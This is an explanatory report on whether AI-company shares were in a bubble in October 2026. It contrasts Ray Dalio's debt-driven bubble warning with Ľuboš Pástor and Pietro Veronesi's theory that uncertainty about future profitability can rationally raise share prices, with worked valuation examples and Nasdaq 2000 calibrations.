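# Ľuboš Pástor's rational-uncertainty account of AI share prices and Ray Dalio's October 2026 bubble warning

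## The October 2026 warning and the Prague lecture

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the chipmakers and data-centre owners that supply them, have dominated stock markets since 2023. Investors and economists disagree over whether their shares are in a bubble, meaning that buyers are paying more than reasonable profit expectations justify. In October 2026, two prominent people gave seemingly opposite answers. Ray Dalio, founder of Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, told a conference in Singapore that AI was a "classic bubble" and close to bursting. Ľuboš Pástor, a finance professor at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, argued in a Prague lecture that high share prices can be a rational response to uncertainty about the future.

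Dominik Stroukal, a columnist for the Czech business daily e15, paired Dalio and Pástor in his column of 14 October, *AI firmy jsou ziskové. Skutečné riziko se skrývá v dluhu* ("AI firms are profitable. The real risk is hidden in debt"). The two did not debate each other, and Pástor had probably finished speaking before Dalio began.

### Singapore, 7 October

Dalio spoke on a panel at the Forbes Global CEO Conference with the heads of the asset manager Franklin Templeton, the Singapore state investor Temasek and Bangkok Bank. Tan (2026) reports in *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates* that he pointed to the market's dependence on a few companies and to the growing debt that investors take on to stay in the AI trade. He expected rising interest rates to end it. He said markets had not yet reached that point in the cycle, but "I think we're close to that."

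Dalio distinguished between "how terrific a technology is and how terrific an investment is," according to the Reuters story that ran as AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). He spoke in the same week that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, two main indexes of American shares, reached record highs, according to Prokerala's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). On the day of Dalio's remarks, Temasek's chief investment officer, Rohit Sipahimalani, told another Singapore conference that the AI narrative was the biggest risk to the market, but added that it seemed very strong for now.

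Dalio had been giving versions of this warning for a year. In October 2025 he told CNBC in Riyadh that his bubble indicator was relatively high. He also said, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and ‘ticking time bomb’ U.S. deficit*, that bubbles do not pop until monetary policy tightens, and that easing looked more likely. In January 2026 he said AI was in "the early stages of a bubble" (Bove, 2026, *Ray Dalio says AI is in ‘the early stages of a bubble’*). On 3 June he told a television interviewer that the AI market showed signs of a bubble that would eventually burst, according to Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026). By August he was comparing the AI bubble to those of 1929 and 2000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). On 22 September Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers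 are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, reported on a World Economic Forum video in which Dalio predicted both an enormous gain in productivity and a bubble with "devastating effects on many people".

Dalio's warning in Singapore was new mostly in its timing. In nine months he had moved from "early stages" to "close", and the reason he had given in Riyadh for expecting a delay no longer held, because borrowing costs in major economies had reached multi-decade highs by October 2026, according to AsiaOne. Anyone who sold on the Riyadh warning missed a further rise, since the indexes stood at records a year later, but Dalio had not said in Riyadh that the market had peaked.

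### Prague, 6 October

The programme of the Czech National Bank's *New Challenges in Central Banking Conference* lists Pástor as keynote speaker at 11:00 on 6 October 2026. Attendance was by invitation, and the event was streamed. Stroukal describes the lecture only as a recent talk on this topic in Prague, given at the central bank's invitation.

The keynote and the talk Stroukal described are very probably the same event, since the speaker, host and city all match and a gap of eight days fits "recently". But the programme gives no title for the keynote, and no slides or recording seem to be public, so nothing confirms that it dealt with AI share prices. Pástor could also have given a second talk at the bank during the same visit, which would fit Stroukal's description just as well.

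If the keynote and the lecture are the same event, Pástor cannot have been answering the Singapore remarks. Tan's report went online at 13:16 Singapore time on 7 October (07:16 in Prague), about twenty hours after the keynote was scheduled to start. Pástor may have had Dalio's earlier, well-known warnings in mind, but the only known link between the lecture and Dalio is Stroukal's column.

The central bank's governor, Aleš Michl, knew Pástor's work months before October. Pástor interviewed him on stage in Chicago on 10 February 2026 and asked about bitcoin, which the bank had bought for a small test portfolio. According to the transcript, *Governor's Talk at UChicago* (Michl, 2026), Michl replied that bitcoin's future value could be very high or could go to zero. He called this kind of "valuation uncertainty" typical of new technologies, where investors learn over time about long-run productivity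 and payoffs, and cited "Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices", a 2009 paper by Pástor and the economist Pietro Veronesi. Stroukal attributes the same idea to the lecture, applied to AI companies instead of bitcoin. Michl's familiarity with the paper makes it a more likely subject for the keynote, though this is circumstantial evidence at best.

### Who said what in the column

Stroukal's column mixes his own opinions with paraphrases of Dalio and Pástor, and for some claims it is unclear whose view is being given. Anyone using the column as evidence of what Pástor thinks first has to work out which claims are Pástor's.

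| Claim | Whose it is |
| --- | --- |
| Valuations of big technology firms are extreme, profit expectations are out of proportion, and the bubble is near bursting | Dalio, in Stroukal's paraphrase |
| Spending on AI infrastructure will exceed $400 billion in 2026, in many cases with unclear returns | Stroukal, who names no source for the estimate |
| Calling the whole boom a classic bubble is too simple | Stroukal |
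| High share prices need not be irrational and may reflect huge uncertainty about future productivity growth | Pástor, in Stroukal's paraphrase |
| Unlike in the dot-com bubble, profitable firms with strong cash flow lead today's market | Unclear |
| Debt pays for a growing share of AI investment, and trouble could spread to banks and credit funds | Unclear, though the page's description credits Pástor with a warning about debt |

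The safest claim to attribute to Pástor is therefore that high prices "need not" be a sign of irrational frenzy, as Stroukal put it in Czech. This is only a claim about what is possible, so a person can hold it and still think that AI shares cost too much in October 2026.

The sentence also concerns productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of work and capital. Productivity can rise without raising profits, which are what shareholders care about. If AI makes every office twice as productive but competition among AI companies drives their prices down to cost, customers get the gain and shareholders get little of it. It is unclear from the paraphrase how Pástor would get from uncertain productivity to uncertain profits.

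The comparison with the dot-com firms, the internet companies whose shares collapsed after 2000, is harder to attribute, but it is best treated as Stroukal's own until a fuller record of the lecture appears. It directly follows his account of the lecture, under a subheading about what is different now, so a quick reader would credit it to Pástor. But the summary at the top of the column includes the same comparison without attributing it to anyone. Many people in this debate have made the point, so Stroukal could have made it without hearing it in the lecture.

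In its short description of the page for search engines, e15 promises to explain why Pástor warns mainly about debt and hidden risks. This is weak evidence, because editors often write such descriptions and condense the content. If the description is accurate, however, Pástor and Dalio both worry about borrowing and disagree less than the column's opening suggests.

Stroukal describes Dalio as objecting to extreme valuations and inflated hopes of profit. In the remarks that AsiaOne and Prokerala reported from Singapore, however, Dalio talks about interest rates, debt and owners who have to sell assets to raise cash. Stroukal may have been drawing on the earlier warnings, and the two complaints are compatible. But a theory of rational pricing is a direct response to the charge that investors expect too much, and is much less useful against the charge that they have borrowed too much and may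 have to sell.

### How a share gets its price

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Because that money will arrive later and may not arrive at all, the buyer pays less than the full amount. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for the wait and the risk.

Suppose a company will earn $100 for its owners ten years from now. An investor who requires a return of 5% a year will pay about $61 for that today, because $61 growing at 5% a year for ten years becomes $100. An investor who requires 10% will pay only about $39. The same change in the discount rate lowers the value of $100 due next year far less, from about $95 to about $91. On this view, the price of a share is the sum of these amounts for every future year's profit.

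"Expected" profit here means the average of all possible profits, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing give an expected profit of $100, even though $100 is not a possible result.

A rise in a share price can thus be justified if investors come to expect more profit or to accept a lower return. An analyst can see the price but has to estimate the profit investors expect and the return they require. When most of the profit lies far in the future, as it does with AI, small differences in those estimates produce large differences in the share's calculated value. This is one reason why competent people can disagree about whether the same share is overpriced.

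The arithmetic also complicates any test of Dalio's forecast. Higher interest rates usually raise the return investors require on shares, which lowers share prices even when the shares were not overvalued. A fall in AI shares after a rise in rates would match Dalio's prediction but would not by itself show that the earlier price had been too high.

### What counts as a bubble

This arithmetic gives the plainest definition of a bubble, which is a price above what an asset's expected profits can justify. This report uses the word in that sense unless a source uses it differently. Under this definition, a price cannot be both rational and a bubble. European Central Bank economists Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) framed the question as such a choice in August 2026, when they asked in *The AI boom* whether investors were showing rational enthusiasm or inflating the next dot-com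 bubble.

Even people who judge by price disagree about whether there is a bubble. The economist Gary Smith sees overheated share prices and another bubble in the making, according to Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, did not think in October that a bubble had formed yet, according to a note above the Reuters story on the Singapore conferences in BNN Bloomberg's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). His evidence is that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and similar companies trade at low multiples compared with their own past. A multiple is the share price divided by a measure such as profit per share. Low multiples are reassuring only to the extent that the profits last, and if the AI boom itself produces those profits, a bust would reduce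 them along with share prices.

Other definitions of a bubble include a cause. An article from Católica Lisbon, a Portuguese business school, describes a surge of demand, driven by speculation and "collective hysteria", that carries value out of touch with reality. The article adds that this appears purely rational from each participant's point of view. For example, someone who buys an overpriced share because a later buyer will pay more may be acting sensibly. Showing that each buyer had good reasons therefore doesn't rule out a bubble under this definition. Pástor needs to show that the profits themselves, properly averaged, are worth the price.

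Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor at the University of Chicago, looks at who is selling. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the market looked frothy but was not in an AI bubble, because the "smart money" had not started selling. This test is appealing because it relies on observable behaviour and needs no forecast of profits in 2036, but its result can change quickly. Early investors can get out by selling shares to the public, and by October the AI company Anthropic was preparing its first public share sale, so Lamont's February conclusion may not apply to the autumn.

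"Bubble" can also mean, more loosely, any steep rise in prices that ends in a steep fall. *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, comes close to Pástor's position here. It holds that technological revolutions bring uncertainty and learning, which generate apparent bubbles that people can recognise only afterwards. If that is right, a price chart cannot show during the boom whether it is a bubble.

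Dalio's use of "bubble" fits none of these definitions neatly. In the September video that Pringle reported, he describes a process in which people want to own a technology that will change the world, over-invest and create debt, and a bust follows. According to investingLive, his indicator tracks who owns the assets and how they paid for them, as well as how high the prices are. A share could be priced exactly as its expected profits justify and still be part of a bubble in Dalio's sense, if enough of its owners bought with borrowed money and will have to sell when the loans become expensive.

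## Dalio's case that AI is a bubble close to bursting

Dalio set out his argument most fully in an essay on X on 20 November 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025) contains a translation. His central claim is that shares crash when too many owners need cash at the same time, which can happen even while the companies are doing well.

### From paper wealth to forced sales

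The essay begins by distinguishing money, which people use to pay bills, from financial wealth, which is what their assets would fetch at current prices. Owners have to sell assets or collect income from them before they can spend any of that wealth.

Financial wealth is also easy to create. Dalio's example is a start-up founder who sells $50 million of shares at a price that values the whole company at $1 billion. That sale sets the price of every other share, creating $950 million of wealth on paper that nobody has paid for. The same happens on a stock exchange, where a small trade revalues all of a company's shares.

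With AI, the process starts with a technology that deserves the enthusiasm. "All great technology changes produce bubbles," Dalio told Bloomberg in June 2026. He said that no company can know how much to spend, and that a company that spends too little loses market share. Each company therefore spends heavily, and the industry as a whole may build more than its customers will pay for, even if every company is acting sensibly.

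Without credit, people would have to give up one thing to buy another, so rising AI share prices would tend to mean falling prices elsewhere. A buyer who borrows can bid up shares without selling anything, but has to repay the debt in money, which only central banks can create. More borrowing therefore increases both paper wealth and the amount of cash that owners will need later.

In a podcast interview that Lichtenberg reported in August 2026, Dalio described how the process ends. An investor buys a stake in an AI company for $100 and borrows against it. When everyone needs cash at once, the stake may sell for only $25, and the investor still owes the whole loan. If the loan was $60, selling the stake leaves a debt of $35. A lender who loses money this way lends less to other customers, so more owners have to sell.

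Dalio's main historical example is the crash of 1929. As he tells it, Americans borrowed to buy shares in the late 1920s, prices rose, and the gains drew in more borrowers. Strong demand for loans then pushed up interest rates, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let them rise. Borrowers sold shares to repay their debts, prices fell, loans went bad, and the decline led to further declines. Relief came in 1933, when President Roosevelt's government devalued the dollar against gold and the Federal Reserve created a lot of new money. Dalio calls this one of the more extreme cases, but he sees the same mechanism in Japan in 1989–90 and in the dot-com crash.

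### What could force owners to sell

In Singapore Dalio emphasised interest rates most. Tan reports that he told the panel "all the supply" was creating pressure for much higher rates, apparently meaning the supply of debt that borrowers want investors to buy. This pressure differs from the central-bank tightening he had named in Riyadh. In November 2025 he again expected no such tightening soon, according to *‘Don’t sell just because there’s a bubble,’ says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2025). In January 2026, Bove reported, he still thought the Federal Reserve would probably favour low rates and inflate the bubble further. But bond investors can push up long-term rates without any decision by a central bank, so Dalio's trigger can occur even when the central bank would prefer low rates.

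He also named wealth taxes and owners' attempts to turn their gains into cash, according to Prokerala. *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns* (Roytburg, 2025) gives the example of a one-time 5% tax on billionaires that California was considering. An owner with $10 billion in shares and little else would owe $500 million and have to sell shares or borrow against them. The richest tenth of Americans own nearly 90% of all shares, so taxes on large fortunes fall on the people who own most of the market.

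In the August podcast Dalio named rising rates and new share sales as the two main forces that end a bubble. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," he said. New shares absorb money that would otherwise support the price of existing ones. By then the rocket company SpaceX had made the largest public share sale in history and was trading below its offer price, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed for public share sales. Dalio also mentioned a friend who runs an AI company and expected a downturn, so he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars to buy struggling competitors.

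The friend's plan points to a weakness in Dalio's argument. If expected profits justify a price of $100, anyone with cash has good reason to buy well before the price reaches $25. The fall Dalio predicts therefore requires that people with cash be scarce, or too frightened to use it. That can happen, but his own account of history includes central banks that created money to relieve the shortage. Forced selling explains a sudden fall in prices well, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall that lasts for years, unless the shares were also overpriced to begin with.

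### Where profits come in

Dalio argues that it can take years or decades to find out whether companies' profits justify their share prices, and that the need for cash comes sooner. This is his reply to people who judge a bubble by whether companies will eventually earn enough. In the English wording quoted by The Wealth Advisor, he wrote that bubbles don't burst because people wake up and decide "there won't be enough revenue and profits to justify the price." He accepts that profits matter for an investment's eventual return.

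Stroukal's description in e15 of Dalio as worried about valuations and profits has some basis. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* that in June 2026 Dalio warned that AI stocks "can be expensive" and cited indicators of sentiment, concentration and valuation. But Dalio's reported remarks in October were mostly about debt, rates and cash, so Stroukal set Pástor's account against the part of the case that Dalio relies on least.

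### The bubble indicator

Dalio does measure prices as part of a "bubble indicator", which he explained in February 2021 in Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*. He defines a bubble there as "an unsustainably high price". The indicator combines six measures, each based on several statistics, and the combined series for US shares goes back to 1910. Dalio gives the readings as percentiles, so a reading at the 82nd percentile is higher than about 82% of past readings.

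| Measure | What it tracks for shares | US market, early 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | How high prices are against traditional yardsticks | 82nd percentile |
| Conditions that prices assume | How fast profits must grow for shares to return more than bonds | 77th percentile |
| New buyers | How many people have recently entered the market | 95th percentile |
| Sentiment | How widespread optimism is | 85th percentile |
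| Leverage | How much buyers rely on borrowing, and on options, which magnify gains and losses in a similar way | Just under the 80th percentile |
| Forward purchases | How heavily companies invest and buy other companies in expectation of growth | Lowest of the six |

The combined reading was around the 77th percentile, compared with the 100th in both 1929 and 2000. About 5% of the thousand largest US companies were in a bubble by these measures, roughly half the share at the peak of the dot-com boom.

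Only the first two measures compare the price of a share with what the company earns or would have to earn. The second is close to the complaint about profits that Stroukal attributes to Dalio. The other four describe the buyers, their mood, their borrowing and the companies' spending plans.

At least two of the measures have probably risen a lot since 2021. Forward purchases were low then because companies had cut investment during the pandemic, but technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Higher bond yields also raise the second measure, because profits then have to grow faster for shares to beat bonds. Outsiders can't calculate the current figures because Dalio keeps secret exactly how the measures are constructed.

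His later public readings are less precise. In November 2025 he put the AI bubble at "about 80%" of the euphoria before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, according to Bove. In June 2026 he said the market was rising "close to—not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000. This seems to be his latest reading, and the news reports from Singapore contain no newer one. It's unclear whether "80%" is on the same scale as the 2021 percentiles, so the change from 77 to 80 may mean little.

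The November essay added a separate measure, the total value of US shares divided by the total amount of money. According to Business Today (2025), that ratio was at its highest level in at least 120 years, and past experience at such levels pointed to near-zero or negative returns after inflation over the next decade. But the ratio also rises when companies become more profitable, which justifies higher share prices, so it cannot by itself distinguish a bubble from a justified rise. The evidence about later returns is also limited, because 120 years contain only twelve non-overlapping decades, and very few of them began with the ratio near its peak.

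### A year of warnings

In late October 2025, Dalio asked in Riyadh, "Is it a bubble? Is it not a bubble?" and said that people would debate it and eventually find out (Fortune, 2025). Less than four weeks later, he told CNBC that there was "definitely a bubble in markets".

"Don't sell just because there's a bubble," Dalio said in the same interview, though he warned of very low returns over the following ten years. Roytburg quotes him as saying that "a lot can go up before the bubble bursts" and reports that he recommended diversifying and hedging, for instance with gold. An investor who followed this advice would have kept some AI shares through the rise of 2026, and so would have missed less of the gain than a headline about a bubble suggests.

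By August 2026, Dalio was using stronger language. He saw "classic signs" of a bubble and agreed with the investor Jeremy Grantham, who had called it the biggest in American history. He also said that a bubble is "a degree thing" and pointed to inexperienced investors buying funds that borrow to magnify the market's moves.

In his September video for the World Economic Forum, Dalio predicted both a great gain in productivity and a devastating bubble, and the two predictions are compatible. Pringle notes that the Nasdaq, an index full of technology shares, rose 86% in 1999 and by October 2002 had fallen 77% from its peak, while the web went on to change the world. Dalio also expects the gains from AI to go mostly to a small group, and most people to benefit too little. AI could therefore succeed as a technology, and the bust could still hurt people who had gained little from the boom. Because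 Dalio is optimistic about the technology, good news about AI models or productivity is almost no help in judging whether he is right about the shares.

### His record on bubbles and crashes

Since 2019, Dalio's public warnings about particular shares have been more accurate than his warnings about the whole financial system.

In August 2019 Dalio wrote that the short-term and long-term debt cycles of the three main reserve currencies were approaching their ends, according to MacroBusiness' *Ray Dalio warns again* (2019). Almost seven years later, in June 2026, he said that US government debt was "past the point of no return" and called the period between the 2026 midterm elections and the 2028 presidential election especially dangerous. The 2019 warning is hard to call wrong because it gave no date, but for the same reason investors could have done little with it.

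The bubble indicator has a better record. In January 2022 Dalio said that the US market was 70% of the way to the level of the greatest bubbles and that emerging technology companies such as Tesla and Roku were in an extreme bubble. By May these "bubble stocks" had fallen by about a third, according to the text Nordot republished. The S&P 500 fell roughly 25% between January and October of that year. In a later commentary, reproduced by GuruFocus and apparently from early 2024, Dalio found the seven largest US technology companies "a bit frothy but not in a full-on bubble". He added that their shares could fall significantly if generative AI disappointed. US shares made large gains in 2024 and 2025, so he was right not to call a bubble.

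These results are respectable, but they cover only a few years and don't show that the indicator can predict when a crash will come. It stood at 70% just before the market fell by a quarter, and at about 80% almost a year before the market set new records. Dalio acknowledged in 2021 that it was "tough to pick the levels and timing of tops and bottoms" with the indicator. He claimed only that it predicts fairly well which shares will do better than others over the next three to five years. In *Ray Dalio- The Popping of the Bubble Stocks*, Dalio (2022) wrote that once a bubble starts to burst, the decline can take a year or two.

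Dalio's claim that the bubble is close to bursting ("I think we're close to that") is the part of his October warning that his own method supports least. It rests on his judgement about rates and debt. A more exact forecast, a 65% to 75% chance of a meaningful correction in AI shares by the end of 2026, came from "Digital Ray", a chatbot that imitates Dalio (Fortune, 2025), so it should not count as his.

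### What would count against him

Dalio's forecast is hard to test because he gives no date, allows for large gains before the bubble bursts and accepts any strong need for cash as a trigger. Some outcomes would still be evidence against it.

The plainest evidence against Dalio's warning would be AI shares holding up while rates rise. That was already happening in the months before he spoke. Yields on long-term government bonds were climbing sharply without hurting shares, and US shares were trading near their highs, according to e15's *Starý strašák investorů ztratil sílu. AI přepsala pravidla akciového trhu* ("Investors' old bogeyman has lost its power. AI has rewritten the rules of the stock market"). Dalio acknowledged in Singapore that higher rates had not "yet had a negative effect on other things", as AsiaOne reports, but he expected the effect to come later. A delay is reasonable,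 since many borrowers pay a new rate only when an old loan runs out, but it becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. If AI shares are still near their records at the end of 2027, and rates are no lower than in October 2026, Dalio was wrong that the bubble was close to bursting.

The weeks after the warning did little to settle whether Dalio was right. AI shares had come under pressure by 21 October, when Lajsek (2026), in *AI akcie pod tlakem* ("AI shares under pressure"), wrote that one could not yet speak of a burst. In mid-November Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, also called AI a bubble. Like Dalio, he placed the burst in the future, and he thought it could cause a recession in the coming years, according to Boháč, in *AI boom může skončit tvrdým pádem* ("The AI boom may end in a hard fall").

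A crash would not prove Dalio right about the cause, either. Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, said in August that there did not appear to be a valuation bubble but that there "may be an earnings bubble". In an earnings bubble, share prices look normal relative to current profits, but those profits are too high to last. Shares would then fall because profits disappointed, which is the cause Dalio plays down. Dalio himself gave another possible cause in June, when he said that a week without chips from Taiwan would make all the AI stocks crash.

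Investors also seem to react to the outlook for profits much faster than his essay allows. In the last week of July 2026, Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10%, while Alphabet fell 4% and Meta nearly 10%. All four had reported strong earnings, and Lichtenberg attributes the gains to the credibility of the companies' spending plans. A general shortage of cash would tend to push all four down together. Whether a future crash fits Dalio's account would depend on who sold and why. Heavy selling by indebted investors, across good and bad companies, would support him. A fall limited to companies whose AI spending had not earned a return would be a more ordinary bust.

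## Pástor's case that uncertainty about profits raises share prices

Dalio's argument is mostly about who owns AI shares and how they paid for them, while Pástor's is about what the shares are worth. Pástor developed his argument with Pietro Veronesi in two papers written after the dot-com crash. *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2002; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2003) explains why investors should pay more for a company whose future profits are hard to predict. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004; published in a journal in 2006) applies the idea to American technology shares at their peak in March 2000. Both papers deal directly with profits, so they avoid the gap between productivity and profits in Stroukal's paraphrase of the lecture.

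### Why uncertain growth raises a price

The simplest version starts with a share whose dividend grows at the same rate forever. If r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate, then

price / next year's dividend = 1 / (r − g).

With r at 10% and g at 6%, the share is worth 25 times its dividend.

Now suppose investors know only that g is either 4% or 8%, with equal probability, so expected growth is still 6%. The share would be worth 16.7 times the dividend at 4% growth and 50 times at 8%, and the average of the two is 33.3. A rational investor would therefore pay a third more for this share than for one certain to grow at 6%.

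The reason is that value is convex in growth, so a rise in growth adds more to the value than an equal fall takes away. Two extra points of growth halve the gap between r and g, which doubles the value. Two fewer points widen the gap by half, which lowers the value by only a third.

When the truth emerges, the share that cost 33.3 either loses half its value or gains half. These outcomes average out, so the price was fair. But after a fall, someone looking back may conclude that buyers were foolish.

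Pástor and Veronesi used this reasoning against the economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who argued in 2002 that Internet companies' profits would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their share prices. If a share costs 50 times its dividend and r is 20%, a growth rate that investors know for certain would have to be 18% to justify the price. If they think growth could lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (a measure of how widely the possibilities spread around their average), expected growth of 13.06% is enough.

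The range of growth rates in this example extends to 19.99% a year, just short of the 20% at which the formula gives an infinite price. About a third of the share's value comes from the top hundredth of that range, and no company can grow that fast forever. So although the formula clearly shows that uncertainty raises the price, it is a poor guide to how much.

### When fast growth has to end

Pástor and Veronesi therefore assume that the unusual growth ends after T years, when competitors catch up. Until then, the company's book value, roughly the assets minus debts shown in its accounts, grows as the company reinvests its profits. From year T on, the company is worth its book value.

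In their example, companies A and B each have a book value of $1 million. A's will certainly grow by 10% a year, reaching $2.59 million after ten years. B's will grow by either 5% or 15% a year, with equal probability, reaching $1.63 million or $4.05 million. The average for B is $2.84 million, about 10% more than A's book value.

More generally, let investors' beliefs about yearly growth follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If r stays the same, uncertainty multiplies the company's value by

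exp(σ²T²/2),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. (The introduction to the 2002 working paper has T instead of T², but the paper's full model approaches the squared form over long periods.) An uncertainty of 3 points over 20 years raises the value by 20%, and 5 points over the same period raises it by 65%. Over ten years, 5 points add only 13%. The effect therefore depends heavily on how long a company can keep its advantage.

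By the same arithmetic, the typical outcome is below the average, because a few enormous successes pull the average up. The average determines the price. With 5 points of uncertainty over 20 years, half of all outcomes are below 61% of the average, and an investor who pays the fair price has about a 69% chance of earning less than the return they required.

The theory therefore predicts that most buyers will be disappointed, so their disappointment cannot show that prices were too high. This also makes the theory hard to test. Whether a price was fair or excessive depends on whether the rare successes were frequent and large enough to justify it, and finding that out can take decades.

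These results assume that uncertainty does not change the discount rate. The 2002 paper justifies this by treating the uncertainty as idiosyncratic risk, which affects a single company. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies can expect such surprises to cancel out, so they have no reason to demand a higher return.

### How the premium shrinks as a company ages

Investors learn how profitable a company is by watching its profits, though a single good year may be luck. In the model they combine each new result with what they already believed, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If uncertainty is σ₀ when the company lists its shares, then after t years

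1/σₜ² = 1/σ₀² + kt.

The constant k is larger when profits are less erratic and return faster to their long-run average. With values typical of American companies, uncertainty that starts at 10 points falls to a little over 4 after ten years.

Because the premium depends on the square of σ, most of it disappears early. In the model, a new company that pays no dividends is worth just over three times its book value, compared with 1.41 times if investors knew its average profitability. Five years later the ratio is about 1.6, even if profits have been exactly as expected.

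In that case, profits of 11% a year would increase book value by roughly 70% over the five years, but the share price would still fall slightly. Investors in young companies earn their required return on average only because a few companies do far better than expected.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American listed companies from 1962 to 2000, counting each company's age from the year it first appeared in the share-price records. The median price was 2.25 times book value for newly listed companies and 1.25 times for ten-year-old ones. Among companies that paid no dividends, the median multiple fell from 2.73 to 1.37 over those ten years. Among dividend payers, it fell from 1.55 to 1.20 by the third year and then stayed flat. The model predicts this difference because a company that pays out its profits has less to reinvest and compound.

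Young companies may simply have better prospects, so the authors compared companies within each year, adjusting for size, debt, dividends, current profitability and the volatility of profits. They also adjusted for the profits and share returns that the companies later achieved, in some versions over the next 25 years. A one-year-old company was still worth over 5% more than an otherwise identical two-year-old. Among companies that paid no dividends, the difference was over 12%, and a one-year-old was worth almost 27% more than a five-year-old.

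The adjustment for later returns is the most relevant to bubbles. If buyers had merely been too optimistic about young companies, those companies' later returns would have been poor, and the adjustment should have removed much of the age effect.

This is fairly good evidence that uncertainty raises prices, but it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to explain a boom. A premium of 27% is very small compared with how high prices were in 1999. Age is also only a proxy for uncertainty, and the versions of the test that use many years of later data include only companies that survived. The prediction that a company's shares become less volatile as investors learn about it failed, since on average they became more volatile. The authors attribute this to a general rise in the volatility of profits over those decades.

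### The Nasdaq at its peak

The Nasdaq Composite index closed at a record 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, up from 1,114 in August 1996. All Nasdaq-listed companies together then traded at 8.55 times their book value. Pástor and Veronesi treated them as one company and calculated how uncertain investors must have been about future profits for that price to be rational.

The answer depends on three assumptions. The first is how much more Nasdaq companies would earn on their book value, on average, than companies on the older New York and American exchanges. The second is the equity premium, the extra yearly return investors require for owning shares instead of safe bonds. The third is how long the Nasdaq companies' earnings advantage would last. The authors gave competition a one-in-twenty chance of ending it each year, so it would last 20 years on average.

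The June 2004 version of the paper has the full set of results. With an equity premium of 3%, Pástor and Veronesi obtained these:

| Expected extra profitability of Nasdaq companies (points a year) | Price-to-book ratio without uncertainty | Uncertainty needed to reach the actual ratio of 8.55 (points) | Volatility that this uncertainty implies (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.63 | 5.06 | 86% |
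| 2 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 59% |
| 3 | 4.87 | 3.38 | 47% |
| 4 | 6.23 | 2.51 | 36% |
| 5 | 8.15 | 0.97 | 28% |

The paper's main check is the last column, which shows volatility, the standard deviation of returns scaled to a year. When investors are very unsure of long-run profitability, each piece of news about profits changes their estimates for decades ahead, so the share price swings more. Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over that year. Assuming extra profitability of 3 points and an uncertainty of 3.38 points therefore matches both the price and its swings. On those assumptions, uncertainty accounts for a little over two-fifths of the price.

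Other combinations also work, such as 2 extra points of profitability with a 2% premium, or 4 extra points with a 4% premium. These premiums are reasonable for the period. In a 2001 survey of 510 academics, the median forecast of the premium was 3%.

The assumption about profitability is harder to accept. In late 1999 Nasdaq companies were earning about 10% a year on their book value, while companies on the older exchanges were earning nearly 19%. Investors had to expect Nasdaq companies to become the more profitable group and remain so for about two decades.

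The paper offers two main pieces of evidence that this was reasonable. Companies that were on Nasdaq in 1972 earned 1.35 percentage points a year more than the others through 1999, which is less than half of the 3 points required. In March 2000, analysts forecast long-term profit growth of 28.8% for Nasdaq companies and 15.1% for the rest. These forecasts show what people believed at the time, but the dispute is over whether such beliefs made sense.

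Some of the model's other assumptions make Nasdaq prices harder to justify. For example, it assumes that a company is worth only its book value once competition arrives, although companies on the older exchanges were worth 1.77 times book value on average. If Nasdaq companies would also end up at 1.77 times book value, one extra point of expected profitability is enough to justify their prices. The random end date, however, makes the prices much easier to justify. If everyone knew that the advantage would last exactly 20 years, investors would need to have expected about 5.5 extra points.

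### Yahoo, Amazon and the rare success

Uncertainty alone was enough to justify the share prices of Microsoft, Intel and Dell. Yahoo, which traded at 78 times book value, needed an uncertainty of 4.40 points and 4 extra percentage points of profitability a year. Under those assumptions, Yahoo had a one-in-152 chance of being more profitable over the next 12 years than Microsoft had been over the previous 12. Pástor and Veronesi don't consider that chance implausibly high.

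Much of Yahoo's calculated value came from even less likely outcomes. When the authors excluded outcomes more than three standard deviations from the average, Yahoo's price-to-book ratio fell from 78 to 56. More than a quarter of the value therefore came from successes with a probability of about one in 740. The authors reply that raising the uncertainty slightly, from 4.40 to 4.72 points, restores the full price and still implies a realistic volatility. That is true, but investors in 2000 could not have determined from the available data whether the right probability was one in 740 or one in 7,400.

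The share prices of Amazon and the travel site Priceline were the hardest to explain. Both companies were losing a lot of money, and each needed about 10 extra percentage points of profitability to justify its price. Even assuming that extra profitability, Amazon's book value would probably be lower in 2014 than in 1999, with only a one-in-ten chance of being more than 2.76 times as high. Since the shares cost 88 times book value, nearly all of the price had to come from cases in which Amazon kept its advantage well beyond 2014.

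Amazon's later success is weak evidence that the market priced technology shares correctly in 2000, because people remember Amazon precisely because it succeeded. A fair test would measure the returns of investors who bought the whole group of similar companies at the peak.

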